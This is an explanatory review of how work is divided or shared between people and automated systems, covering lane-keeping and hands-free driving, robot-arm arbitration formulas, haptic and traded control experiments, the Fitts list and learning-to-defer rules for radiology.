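# Partitioned and blended control between people and AI assistants

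## What is the difference between dividing a task with a machine and sharing it?

A growing number of jobs pair a person with a machine that could do part of the work alone. For example, a driver steers a car that can also steer itself, and a radiologist reads scans that software has also read. Designers can divide the work through partitioned control, in which a rule assigns each case, step or period of the job to either the person or the machine. They can also have the two share the work through blended control, in which person and machine work on the same decision at the same time and the result depends on both.

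Carmakers sell both designs for steering. Lane-keeping assistance applies a light torque to the steering wheel to guide the car along its lane. The driver keeps both hands on the wheel, feels the pull, and either goes along with it or pushes against it. The front wheels follow the combined effort, so this is blended control. Other systems do all the steering for periods of the drive, while the driver's hands are off the wheel, so this is partitioned control. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, describes one due in Germany at the end of 2026, which works on motorways at up to 130 km/h and can start an overtaking manoeuvre by itself.

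The two designs can run on the same technology. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that the same automated driving system can either push on the wheel alongside the driver or take over the steering.

### Sharing and trading control

The terms "sharing" and "trading" control come from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways of operating undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In a passage that de Winter and colleagues quote, they say a person and a computer share control when they are "working on the same task at the same time", and trade control when they work on the same task at different times. Either side can start a trade. For example, a driver can switch on the automation with a button, while an emergency brake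 cuts in without any command from the driver.

*A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) defines shared control more strictly than by timing alone. People and robots share control when they are "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle to perform a dynamic task" that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. "Congruently" refers to timing and excludes traded control. A perception-action cycle is the loop in which an agent senses a situation, acts on it and senses the effect. This excludes warnings and decision-support systems, which help only with the sensing and leave the action to the person. In some military aircraft, the pilot and a stabilising computer work at the same time but on different tasks. No pilot could fly these aircraft without the computer, so the condition that either could do the task alone excludes them.

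The definition comes with a design principle that each party should directly perceive how the other is altering its intention, without waiting to see how the vehicle moves. A driver holding a guided steering wheel can feel a disagreement before the car changes course. Abbink and colleagues also allow sharing beyond physical control, at the level of a plan or a decision, and give the example of a wheelchair that its user controls through brain signals. The user and the chair decide together where to turn, and the chair has to signal its choice early enough for the user to overrule it.

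Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, illustrate the strict sense of shared control with two people carrying a table, who share control of it through the forces they both exert. A third person who calls out "turn around" also affects where the table goes but has no hand on it, so that person is cooperating but not sharing control in the strict sense. They think writers who extend "shared control" beyond physical contact, for instance to speech, should say so openly.

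Many writers use these terms less carefully. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to about twenty years later. They treat the two terms as one because their meanings now overlap so much. Of the 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed under that joint heading, 12 used traded control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists "partitioning" as a type of sharing, with the example of a driver who steers while the computer holds the speed. By this section's definitions, that driver and computer have partitioned the job rather than shared it. Because writers use the labels differently, it is safer to look at what each party does.

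### Blending in the broad sense

Blended control is an extension of this kind. It still requires that both parties work on one decision and that both affect the result, but it doesn't require them to act on each other in a closed loop.

AI advice on a scan then counts as blended. Suppose software outlines a suspicious patch on an X-ray and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. Under the strict definition this is decision support, because the software takes no action and the outline doesn't move if the radiologist disagrees. Yet the decision depends on both what the radiologist saw and what the software outlined. Code completion works in much the same way. A copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code or answers questions while the programmer writes, offers the rest of a line, and the programmer accepts it, changes it or keeps typing.

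The term "blended" is so broad that it can obscure differences between designs. In guided steering, the person and the machine continuously exert torque on the same wheel, whereas advice goes only from the machine to the person, who has to read and weigh it. A good result for guided steering in a driving simulator is therefore weak evidence about AI advice in radiology, even though both designs are blended.

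### Dividing by case, by step or by time

A hospital divides work by case when software reports on the scans where its confidence is high and radiologists read the rest. Passing a case to a person under such a rule is called *deferral*. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which dividing cases this way brought most of the gain, and showing the software's predictions to the people who handled the remaining cases added little.

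Division by step splits a single case into stages. Inagaki sets out four that a designer can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. ROBODOC, one of the first surgical robots in clinical use, divides bone surgery this way. The surgeon chooses an implant and its position from CT images, and the robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can abort. The RIO robotic arm instead blends its control with the surgeon's. The surgeon guides the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned region. Abbink and colleagues class RIO as haptic shared control, which means control shared through forces the person feels.

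Dividing a task by time is the same as trading control. In Inagaki's example, airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at take-off, may give the vertical part to the automation during the climb, and often give it both parts while cruising. The labels "shared" and "traded" apply to single functions, not whole vehicles. For example, a driver with a guided steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed.

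Supervising a machine means watching the work assigned to it and stepping in when it fails. This blurs the line between dividing and sharing a task, because a supervisor who overrules the machine also affects the result. The ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank helps to place the line. At level 4, the computer suggests one action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object and then acts. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person has contributed to that particular decision, so control is blended. From level 6 upwards, the machine can act without the person's input, so the decision is assigned to the machine even if someone is supervising.

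This rule is hard to apply to coding agents, which are AI systems that take a described task and edit files, run code and run tests by themselves. It makes more sense to call this arrangement partition, because the agent makes many smaller decisions on its own before the programmer reviews the work. It still looks like level 5 in one respect, since the programmer may have to approve the finished work.

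Applied to six systems, the definitions give this result:

| System | What each party does | Design | Shared control in the strict sense? | Who checks the machine's share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping torque | Driver and motor turn the same wheel | Blended | Yes | The driver, by feel |
| Hands-off motorway driving | Car steers and holds its speed; driver watches | Partitioned by time | No | The driver, the whole time |
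| Polyp detector drawn over live video | Software marks possible growths in the bowel; doctor steers the camera and judges | Blended | No | The doctor, mark by mark |
| AI that reports some scans alone | Software reports the scans assigned to it; radiologists read the others | Partitioned by case | No | Nobody, for those scans |
| Copilot | Assistant suggests code; programmer accepts, edits or ignores it | Blended | No | The programmer, suggestion by suggestion |
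| Coding agent | Agent carries out a described task; programmer sets it and may review the result | Partitioned by step | No | The programmer afterwards, or nobody |

Lane-keeping torque is the only system here that meets the strict definition, and it does so imperfectly in the cars on sale. De Winter and colleagues observe that the forces can become too weak for a driver to notice. Volvo's Pilot Assist needs status lights and warnings to keep the driver's hands on the wheel.

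### Partition with and without supervision

A partition is unsupervised if nobody checks the machine's share of the work, and supervised if a person has to watch the machine do it. The person's job is quite different in the two cases, even if the machine's is identical.

Mercedes-Benz has announced a system of each kind. The one it presented in 2021 ran on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and left the driver free to work or read the news until it asked them to take over, which it could do ten seconds in advance. The hands-free system of 2026 runs at more than twice that speed, but Ashby reports that drivers must always be ready to take over, so it covers more of the driving yet leaves the driver less free. The car industry places the boundary between the two kinds at the step from Level 2 to Level 3 on the scale of the standards body SAE. The company's planned system for city streets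 is also at Level 2. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a car that can drive from start to destination as long as the driver directly supervises it. General Motors plans to reach Level 3 with an "eyes-off" system, which Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, says will appear first on the Escalade IQ.

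Confusing the two forms makes the evidence on partition look more contradictory than it is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. On both comparisons, the combination did better when the person and AI divided the labour, for example by taking different sub-tasks. Driving research seems to conflict with this finding. Many simulator studies have found that some drivers fail to take back control in time after the car has been steering for them.

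The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that a person with their own sub-task has work to do, while the driver of a hands-off car only watches a machine. This is an inference, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared separate experiments rather than testing both designs on the same task. They call this part of their analysis exploratory, since experiments that divide the labour may also differ in other ways. Still, the explanation agrees with *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still regards them as responsible for the outcome. The paper also calls it poor design to automate whenever feasible.

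The classic statement of this worry is Bainbridge's earlier paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

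People are badly suited to the monitoring. Bainbridge noted from earlier vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it for deciding faster than a person and taking more into account. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task".

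Taking over is hard for other reasons. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has been watching an automated process may have lost some of that skill. The operator has to step in when something is probably wrong with the plant and the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator also has no time to get a feel for the state of the process, whereas manual operators used to come into the control room up to half an hour early to do this. Better automation gives operators less practice, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

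Bainbridge drew on existing research and did not run an experiment comparing partitioned and blended control. In partitioned control, the monitoring problem arises only when a person has to supervise the machine, but the person loses practice either way. Blended designs have problems too. Bainbridge warned that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone, and gets no practice in thinking the problem through.

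### Testing for skill, vigilance and attribution

We can compare the two designs by how good the results are while everything works. Given Bainbridge's argument, we should also test whether people keep their skill and stay vigilant enough to catch the machine's errors. Because responsibility matters too, we should also test attribution, which is whether anyone can tell afterwards who caused an error.

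Few experiments have run such a test on both designs. De Winter and colleagues knew of only a handful that had studied sharing and trading side by side. In one of these direct comparisons, *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks*, Hofland, Wildenbeest and colleagues measured how operators of a remote-controlled household robot behaved and how long they needed under each design. A fair comparison needs the same underlying software in both designs. It must also include conditions the machine was not designed for, as Abbink and colleagues insist, because otherwise the machine's limits never show. Samples are often small, too. Of the 195 robotics papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the median study with more than two had 10.

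**Skill** here means the ability to do the task unaided, and deskilling is the loss of that ability. Researchers can measure skill directly by taking the machine away after a period of use and comparing people's performance with their earlier performance, or with that of people who kept working by hand. Such studies are hard to arrange because one group has to give up the automation for a long time, and most evidence from aviation is only correlational. For instance, short-haul pilots flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups also flew different aircraft.

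The timing of the test also matters. Ammons and colleagues (1958), whose results de Winter and colleagues re-plot, trained people to keep a model plane level and pointed straight ahead, then tested them again after a break. After one or two years without practice, people performed clearly worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. A short test would have shown only the loss. Whether the loss or the recovery matters more depends on how much time the job allows, since a driver who has to take over before a bend does not have 15 minutes to recover.

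**Vigilance** is harder to observe, since a person who looks attentive may be thinking of something else. Researchers can freeze a simulation without warning and ask the person what is happening around the vehicle and what will happen next. They can also question people while they work or track their eyes. The most direct method is to make the machine fail on purpose and record whether and how soon the person notices. Reaction time has become a standard measure in driving research, and one review counted 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system.

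Researchers count two kinds of error when people use machines that give advice. A person commits an *error of commission* by following bad advice even though other information contradicts it, and an *error of omission* by failing to act because the machine gave no advice. Both can show automation bias, which is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The opposite fault, automation neglect, is rejecting output that was right. A study that counts only the machine errors people catch will miss it. De Winter and Abbink disagree with each other about whether blending or partition does more to help people catch the machine's errors.

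Attributing a result to the person or the machine depends on records. Under partition, an investigator can start from the assignment rule and a log of who had control. Under blended control, the investigator has to separate two contributions to a single result, such as the driver's torque and the motor's. This is even harder when a machine advises a radiologist on a scan, because no instrument records what the radiologist would have decided without the advice. Under supervised partition, even when the log clearly shows that the machine failed, people can still dispute whether the supervisor should have caught the failure.

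In a survey that de Winter and colleagues cite, Beckers and colleagues (2022) described a crash that followed a sudden failure of the automation and asked people whom they blamed. The driver could in principle have prevented the crash by staying aware of the situation. Respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or the legislator.

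## How does a shared controller combine a person's command with the machine's?

A guided steering wheel physically combines the driver's effort with the motor's, since both turn the same wheel. When someone drives a robot arm with an ordinary joystick, the person and the machine have no shared part to push on, so a rule has to combine the joystick's command and the one the software computes into a single movement. Engineers call this rule *arbitration*.

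Much of the research concerns robot arms for people with disabilities. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 49 were about assistive robots, the largest group. Steering a robot hand to a cup with a joystick is slow because the hand can move in three directions and rotate around three axes, while a joystick usually moves in only two or three directions. The software can control the remaining movements if it has inferred that the person wants the cup.

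### From joystick to movement

The software in a typical shared-autonomy arm repeats the same cycle many times a second. It reads the joystick and estimates which object the person is trying to reach. It computes its own movement towards that object, combines this with the person's command and sends the result to the motors. The person sees the arm move and adjusts the joystick, and the next cycle starts from the new reading.

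*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to infer the person's goal. Probabilistic methods keep a probability for each possible goal and update it with every reading. Neural networks can learn to map signals such as muscle activity or gaze to an intention, but they perform poorly on intentions missing from their training data. Other methods use an explicit model of how people move or choose to find a goal that would explain the observed movement. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) uses a very simple rule, treating whichever object the robot's hand points at most directly as the likely target.

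Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, brought earlier ways of combining the commands under one scheme, which they call policy blending. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In its common form, policy blending is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

Here u_human is the person's command, u_machine is the machine's, and u is the command the arm carries out. All three can be speeds, forces or positions. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on the software's confidence in its prediction of what the person wants.

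Suppose a mug stands ahead of the robot's hand and to the right, and a bowl stands directly to its left. The software starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It treats a push forward as four times as likely from someone who wants the mug, and a push to the left as four times as likely from someone who wants the bowl. It sets α to the difference between the two probabilities, so it gives no help while both goals are equally likely. The machine's own command towards the mug is 8 cm/s forward and 6 cm/s to the right. The person pushes forward twice, then decides on the bowl and pushes left twice:

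| Person's command | Probability of the mug | α | Movement of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s forward | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8.8 cm/s forward, 3.6 cm/s right |
| 10 cm/s forward | 0.94 | 0.88 | 8.2 cm/s forward, 5.3 cm/s right |
| 10 cm/s left | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.8 cm/s forward, 0.4 cm/s left |
| 10 cm/s left | 0.50 | 0 | 10 cm/s left |

In the first row, the forward speed is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 cm/s. The machine's help is useful there because the hand drifts towards the mug without the person pushing right. In the third row, the help hinders the person, because a full push to the left barely moves the hand sideways and the hand keeps moving towards a mug the person no longer wants.

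*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a general weakness of confidence-based blending. The person often loses authority when the software's confidence in its prediction is high, and if the prediction is wrong, the person has to fight the assistance. The paper also cites earlier studies in which some users preferred to keep control even though the task took longer.

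After a later user study, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself as well as in the user, and on who the user is. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) base the timing of help on the operator's mood. Their software estimates mood from facial video, heart signals and arm movements, and starts to help once signs of stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness have lasted a second. The machine then moves one of two robot arms while the operator keeps driving the other. Among 30 people, this help increased focused or happy states by up to 39.7% over manual control, but task performance stayed about the same.

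### When the average is worse than either command

A weighted average works only if the commands between two good commands are also good. Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle. The person steers left (−1) and the machine steers right (+1). Either command would avoid the obstacle. With α = 0.5, the result is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0, and the robot drives straight into it. A slightly different weight doesn't help much. If every command between −0.3 and +0.3 leads to a collision, so does every α between 0.35 and 0.65.

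*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) traces the problem to an assumption in linear blending. The method represents the machine's plan as a single best path with some spread around it, even when the surroundings offer several good paths. The machine's path may be the best on its side of the obstacle, but the person may choose the other side.

Tuning α in advance is unreliable too. Maeda simulated a robot following a recorded path, then moved an obstacle into its way and added a virtual operator that pushed the robot aside whenever it came close. A higher α leaves more of the work to the robot, so the best α was the highest one that still let the operator prevent a collision. It was 0.1 in one layout and 0.6 in the other, so a robot tuned on the second layout would have collided with the obstacle in the first.

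One remedy is to give the person more authority where the paths divide. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a controller to do this using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The software detects such a point when its own distribution of possible directions has more than one peak, for example because there are two ways round an obstacle or two candidate objects. In the example above, α would fall towards 0 and the robot would follow the person's command to go left.

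If α can only be 0 or 1, the controller switches between person and machine instead of averaging their commands, which is traded control. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) therefore treats switching as a special case of blending. That is correct mathematically, but switching changes the person's job a good deal, as section 1 described for drivers who only watch.

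### Help without a weighted average

Several methods avoid averaging the two commands. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) compares policy blending to wiring in parallel, because the two commands stay separate until they are combined at the end. It compares what it calls policy shaping to wiring in series, because the person's command feeds into the machine's computation and only the machine's output reaches the motors.

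Javdani and colleagues designed a method of this kind for cases where the goal is still uncertain. As Oh, Wu and colleagues describe it, the software chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of finishing the task, weighting each possible goal by its probability. If two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the arm can help at once. The confidence rule in the mug-and-bowl example would give no help here, because neither cup is more likely than the other.

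Another approach keeps the movement as close as possible to the person's command. Reddy and colleagues, whose work Yousefi and colleagues summarise, trained software to find actions that perform well and still resemble what the person asked for. Broad and colleagues developed a stricter version that leaves the person's command alone unless it would lead to an unsafe state. In the obstacle example, such a controller would not use the machine's own route to the right. It would pass on the person's command of −1 unchanged, and might correct a careless command of −0.2 to just beyond −0.3.

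The software built by Oh and colleagues corrects a person's command more strongly near an obstacle or a goal, where the direction of the machine's policy changes quickly, and leaves the person more authority elsewhere. In a preliminary study, 16 people used it to pick up and place objects with a simulated arm. The team reports that participants worked more efficiently with it than with the other methods tested.

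Maeda also used no explicit α. The robot follows a path that keeps pulling it towards the goal, so it gradually recovers after each push from the person. The method avoided every collision in both layouts of the obstacle simulation. Eleven people then tried it on a simulated mobile robot. They performed about as well as when they did all the steering, and intervened far less, often by more than 60%.

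These results support assistance over manual control, or one form of blending over another. They provide no evidence about partitioned control, because none of the studies compared it with blended control. Yousefi and colleagues note that people have reported less comfort with policy shaping, a more elaborate method, even in some cases where it performed better.

### Sharing control through force

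In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both move the same joystick or handle, whereas only the person moves an ordinary joystick. A motor in the handle pushes the person's hand towards the machine's path, and the robot follows the handle. The motor usually acts like a spring, pushing harder the further the handle is from the path.

In their drawer experiment at Delft University of Technology, Hofland and colleagues used a spring of 100 newtons per metre to pull a person's hand toward the path. A hand 4 cm away would feel a pull of 4 newtons, about the weight of 400 grams. They capped the force at 10 newtons so that people could always resist it. In a pilot study, people had fought against a stiffer spring.

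The person sets the arbitration here by how firmly they hold the handle, so the software doesn't need to infer anything. As a simplification, we can treat the person's arm as a second spring that pulls towards where the person wants to go. If the two springs are equally stiff, the handle settles halfway between the two targets, and α is 0.5. If the person tenses their arm until it is nine times as stiff as the guidance, the handle settles a tenth of the way from the person's target to the machine's, and α is 0.1.

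Hofland and colleagues compared this design with traded control. Twelve people used a force-feedback handle to open a drawer with a simulated household robot, which they saw through two camera views on a screen. Under haptic shared control, they moved the robot while the guidance pulled at their hand. Under traded control, the robot followed the same path by itself until the person pressed the space bar. The person then had to finish manually, without guidance, and could not hand control back. Everyone also did the task under manual control as a baseline, and the order of the three conditions varied between people.

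The machine's model of the drawer was accurate in half of the 24 trials under each assisted design. In the other half it placed the drawer 4 cm away from its real position, in one of several directions. The opening in the handle was only 4.5 cm wide, so a robot left to itself would miss it or jam. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Model | By hand | Haptic shared control | Traded control |
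|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to open the drawer | Accurate | 6.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| | 4 cm off | | 6.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Peak collision force near the handle | Accurate | 61 N | 65 N | 20 N |
| | 4 cm off | | 64 N | 63 N |
| Contact with the tabletop | Accurate | 0.29 s | 0.18 s | 0.01 s |
| | 4 cm off | | 0.35 s | 1.39 s |

With an accurate model, both assisted designs took the same time, but under traded control the robot hit the handle with about a third of the force. It did the whole movement by itself in 97% of these traded-control trials. Hofland and colleagues had expected traded control to be faster as well. They attribute the tie to the limit they set on the robot's speed so that people could follow its movements and step in.

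When the model was off by 4 cm, traded control took about three seconds longer than haptic shared control, and the robot pressed against the tabletop about four times as long under traded control. People watching the robot on the screen were slow to notice that it had jammed, whereas people with a hand on the handle had often corrected its path before it jammed. Across all trials, the difference in time was not statistically significant, and people rated the two designs about equally useful and satisfying.

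The test favoured traded control in some ways. Hofland and colleagues excluded the countdown before each takeover from the recorded times. The machine also failed so often that people had good reason to watch it, and they would probably react later if failures were rarer. But rarer failures would also make the slow trials matter less. If these averages held with one model error in a hundred trials, traded control would lose only about 0.03 seconds per drawer and keep its gentler touch in the other ninety-nine. Hofland and colleagues favour traded control where errors are very uncommon, as in factories, and haptic shared control where small errors are common or people have to react quickly. That seems fair, though the experiment did not vary the error rate, and its 12 participants were young people from a university campus.

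### Blending with large pretrained policies

Recent work uses a vision-language-action model to generate the machine's command in the blend. The model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and produces the robot's movements. Developers train it on large collections of robot data, so it can attempt many tasks without a separate planner for each. But it can still fail when an object is in an unfamiliar place.

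Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, left such a model as it was and combined its output with a person's gamepad commands. Whenever the person let go, the model had full control. For the moments when the person did steer, they compared three rules:

- **Takeover** sets α to 0, so the person's command replaces the model's. This is traded control.
- **Equal blending** fixes α at 0.5.
- **Agreement-weighted blending** calculates α from the angle between the two commands. It is 0.998 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0.002 if they are opposed.

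Fourteen people tried each rule on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also tried each rule on two tasks with a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. They did not know which rule was active. Afterwards they rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire, where lower is better.

| Measure | Setting | Model alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement-weighted |
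|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| | Real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Workload | Simulation | | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| | Real arm | | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules clearly beat both the person alone and the model alone, and people had to steer less than half the time. In simulation, only agreement-weighted blending was significantly more successful than the person alone. Equal blending gave no gain there, probably because one task required long movements in the direction opposite to the model's commands, and equal and opposite commands cancel out.

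This direct comparison of blended and traded control with the same machine has no clear winner. Takeover had the highest success rate on the real arm and agreement-weighted blending had the highest in simulation, but Zhou and colleagues tested each rule against the person alone and the model alone, not against the other rules. Takeover did well with a model that usually failed, so the drawer experiment can't be explained simply by traded control always being worse when the machine errs. Takeover probably did well here because people could step in by moving a stick and hand back control by letting go, whereas the drawer operators had to press a key and then finish the job alone.

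The agreement rule does not fix the averaging failure. Suppose the person steers forward and left around an obstacle while the model steers forward and right, so that their commands are at right angles. The rule then sets α to 0.5, the sideways parts cancel, and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that objects can run into obstacles this way. The person can correct the path by steering directly against the model's movement, which brings α close to 0.

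People needed to steer much less when the model was better. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, the model alone completed 91.3% of the steps it attempted. Agreement-weighted help from an expert user raised this to 94.9%, with the user steering only 13.7% of the time. The gain was larger on chains of five steps, where one error can make later steps fail. Success on the fifth step rose from 63.3% to 76.7%.

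*Assistron* (2026) also combines a person's commands with an existing model, but it feeds the commands into the process that generates the model's movements. In one demonstration, the arm ran automatically more than half the time, but the user still had to guide a pen over a red cup and help the arm back away from a drawer.

Better performance did not always make people want the help. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience controlling robot arms. He was 15.5% faster with it on the real arm and succeeded just as often, yet he reported a higher workload under all three rules and ranked steering by himself first. His lack of training with the blended system may partly explain both. But they also cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some users chose to keep more control even though it reduced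 their performance. In the main study, by contrast, none of the 13 participants ranked steering alone first on the real arm.

### Where the outputs cannot be averaged

Even on a robot arm, some commands can't be averaged. A gripper is either opening or closing, so Zhou and colleagues left it out of the weighted average. On the real arm, if the user opens or closes the gripper, the model cannot reverse this for five seconds. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* gives the example of a robot that takes single commands such as "up" and "right", which have no command halfway between them.

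Text and diagnoses mostly cannot be averaged. Half of one line of code and half of another do not make a working line. Someone could average a radiologist's and a program's estimates of the chance of cancer, but the hospital must still decide whether to call the patient back. In both fields, the usual tools leave the combining to the person, who accepts, edits or rejects the machine's output. Accepting and rejecting resemble α = 1 and α = 0. Editing has no counterpart in the formula, because a programmer who reads a suggestion and then writes something better may end up with code that neither draft contained.

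Designers of such tools can still use the tool's confidence, for example to hide suggestions that are probably wrong. But the person no longer feels a pull that grows as they and the machine disagree more, and accepting a fluent wrong answer takes no more effort than accepting a right one. Errors can also take longer to notice and correct. A joystick user sees the robot arm drift and pushes back within a fraction of a second, whereas a wrong line of code may cause no visible trouble until the program runs under conditions that nobody tested.

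## How does a divided design decide who does what?

Every partition needs a rule that assigns the work. The best-known early rule dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. The report lists six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines seemed to surpass people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce it in full. Shortened slightly, it reads:

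| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
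| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person, but the 1951 report also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. Part of the left-hand column is now out of date. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning now works mainly by induction.

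The list also contains no numbers. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Fitts's group saw the need for a research programme to measure human performance so that designers could properly compare people with machines.

### The objection to Fitts's list

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole approach. (MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", is a nickname for the list.) Anyone who divides work by such a list assumes that a machine can take over one function and leave the rest of the job unchanged. But automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Suppose a hospital gives its easy scans to software. The radiologist's remaining work changes too, because nearly every scan is now doubtful and the day has no easy stretches. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how people and machines can get along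 together.

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory of which functions end up automated, rather than as a design manual. It does well as such a theory, since designers mostly automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people. Theories that stress cooperation between people and machines are hard to test and don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function.

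The 1951 report also anticipated much of the criticism, including the points about monitoring, taking over and lost skill that Bainbridge made famous three decades later. Fitts was less attached to the list than its defenders are, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Designers can't avoid assigning functions, so Dekker and Woods's advice to drop the question is hard to follow. But their objection matters in practice to anyone who divides work by comparing error rates, because the division changes which cases a person sees, and the person's earlier error rate may no longer hold.

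### Deferral

Fitts's list assigns whole kinds of work, while deferral assigns one case at a time. For each case, the system estimates the *expected loss* of letting the machine decide, which is the probability of each possible error multiplied by its cost. It makes the same estimate for the person. The machine keeps case x if

L_machine(x) < L_person(x) + c

where c is a charge for asking the person, such as the value of their time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) builds the cost of deferring from these same two parts, the expert's errors and a fixed charge.

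Because the rule weighs errors by how much harm they do, the software may have to defer to the radiologist on a case it is fairly sure about. Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless recalls, the radiologist's expected loss on each of two scans equals 0.15 needless recalls, and consulting the radiologist adds no further loss. The software would call the first scan clear, with a 1% risk of missing a cancer. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which is higher than the radiologist's, so it should defer. It would recall the second patient, with a 10% risk that the recall is needless. Its expected loss there is 0.1, which is lower than the radiologist's, so it should keep the case.

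The rule also depends on how good the person is at the task. A machine that is unsure of a case should still keep it if the person would probably do worse. Systems that defer whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold do not account for this.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a system that takes the person's ability into account. The training data contain past cases, each with the correct answer and the decision a person made. The system learns a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which determines when to pass a case to the person. One neural network can do both jobs if "defer" is added as a label alongside diagnoses such as "healthy" and "ill".

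The network can't learn by counting errors, because a tiny change in its settings usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute that extends cross-entropy, a standard training measure for classifiers. It rewards the network for putting weight on the correct answer and, whenever the person was right, on "defer" as well.

Suppose 80% of the scans of a certain kind are healthy and 20% are ill, and the person read 90% of them correctly. The best weights for "healthy", "ill" and "defer" are in the ratio 80:20:90, which gives 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest weight, so the system passes these scans to the person. If the person had read only 70% correctly, "healthy" would have had the largest weight, and the system would have labelled the scans healthy itself.

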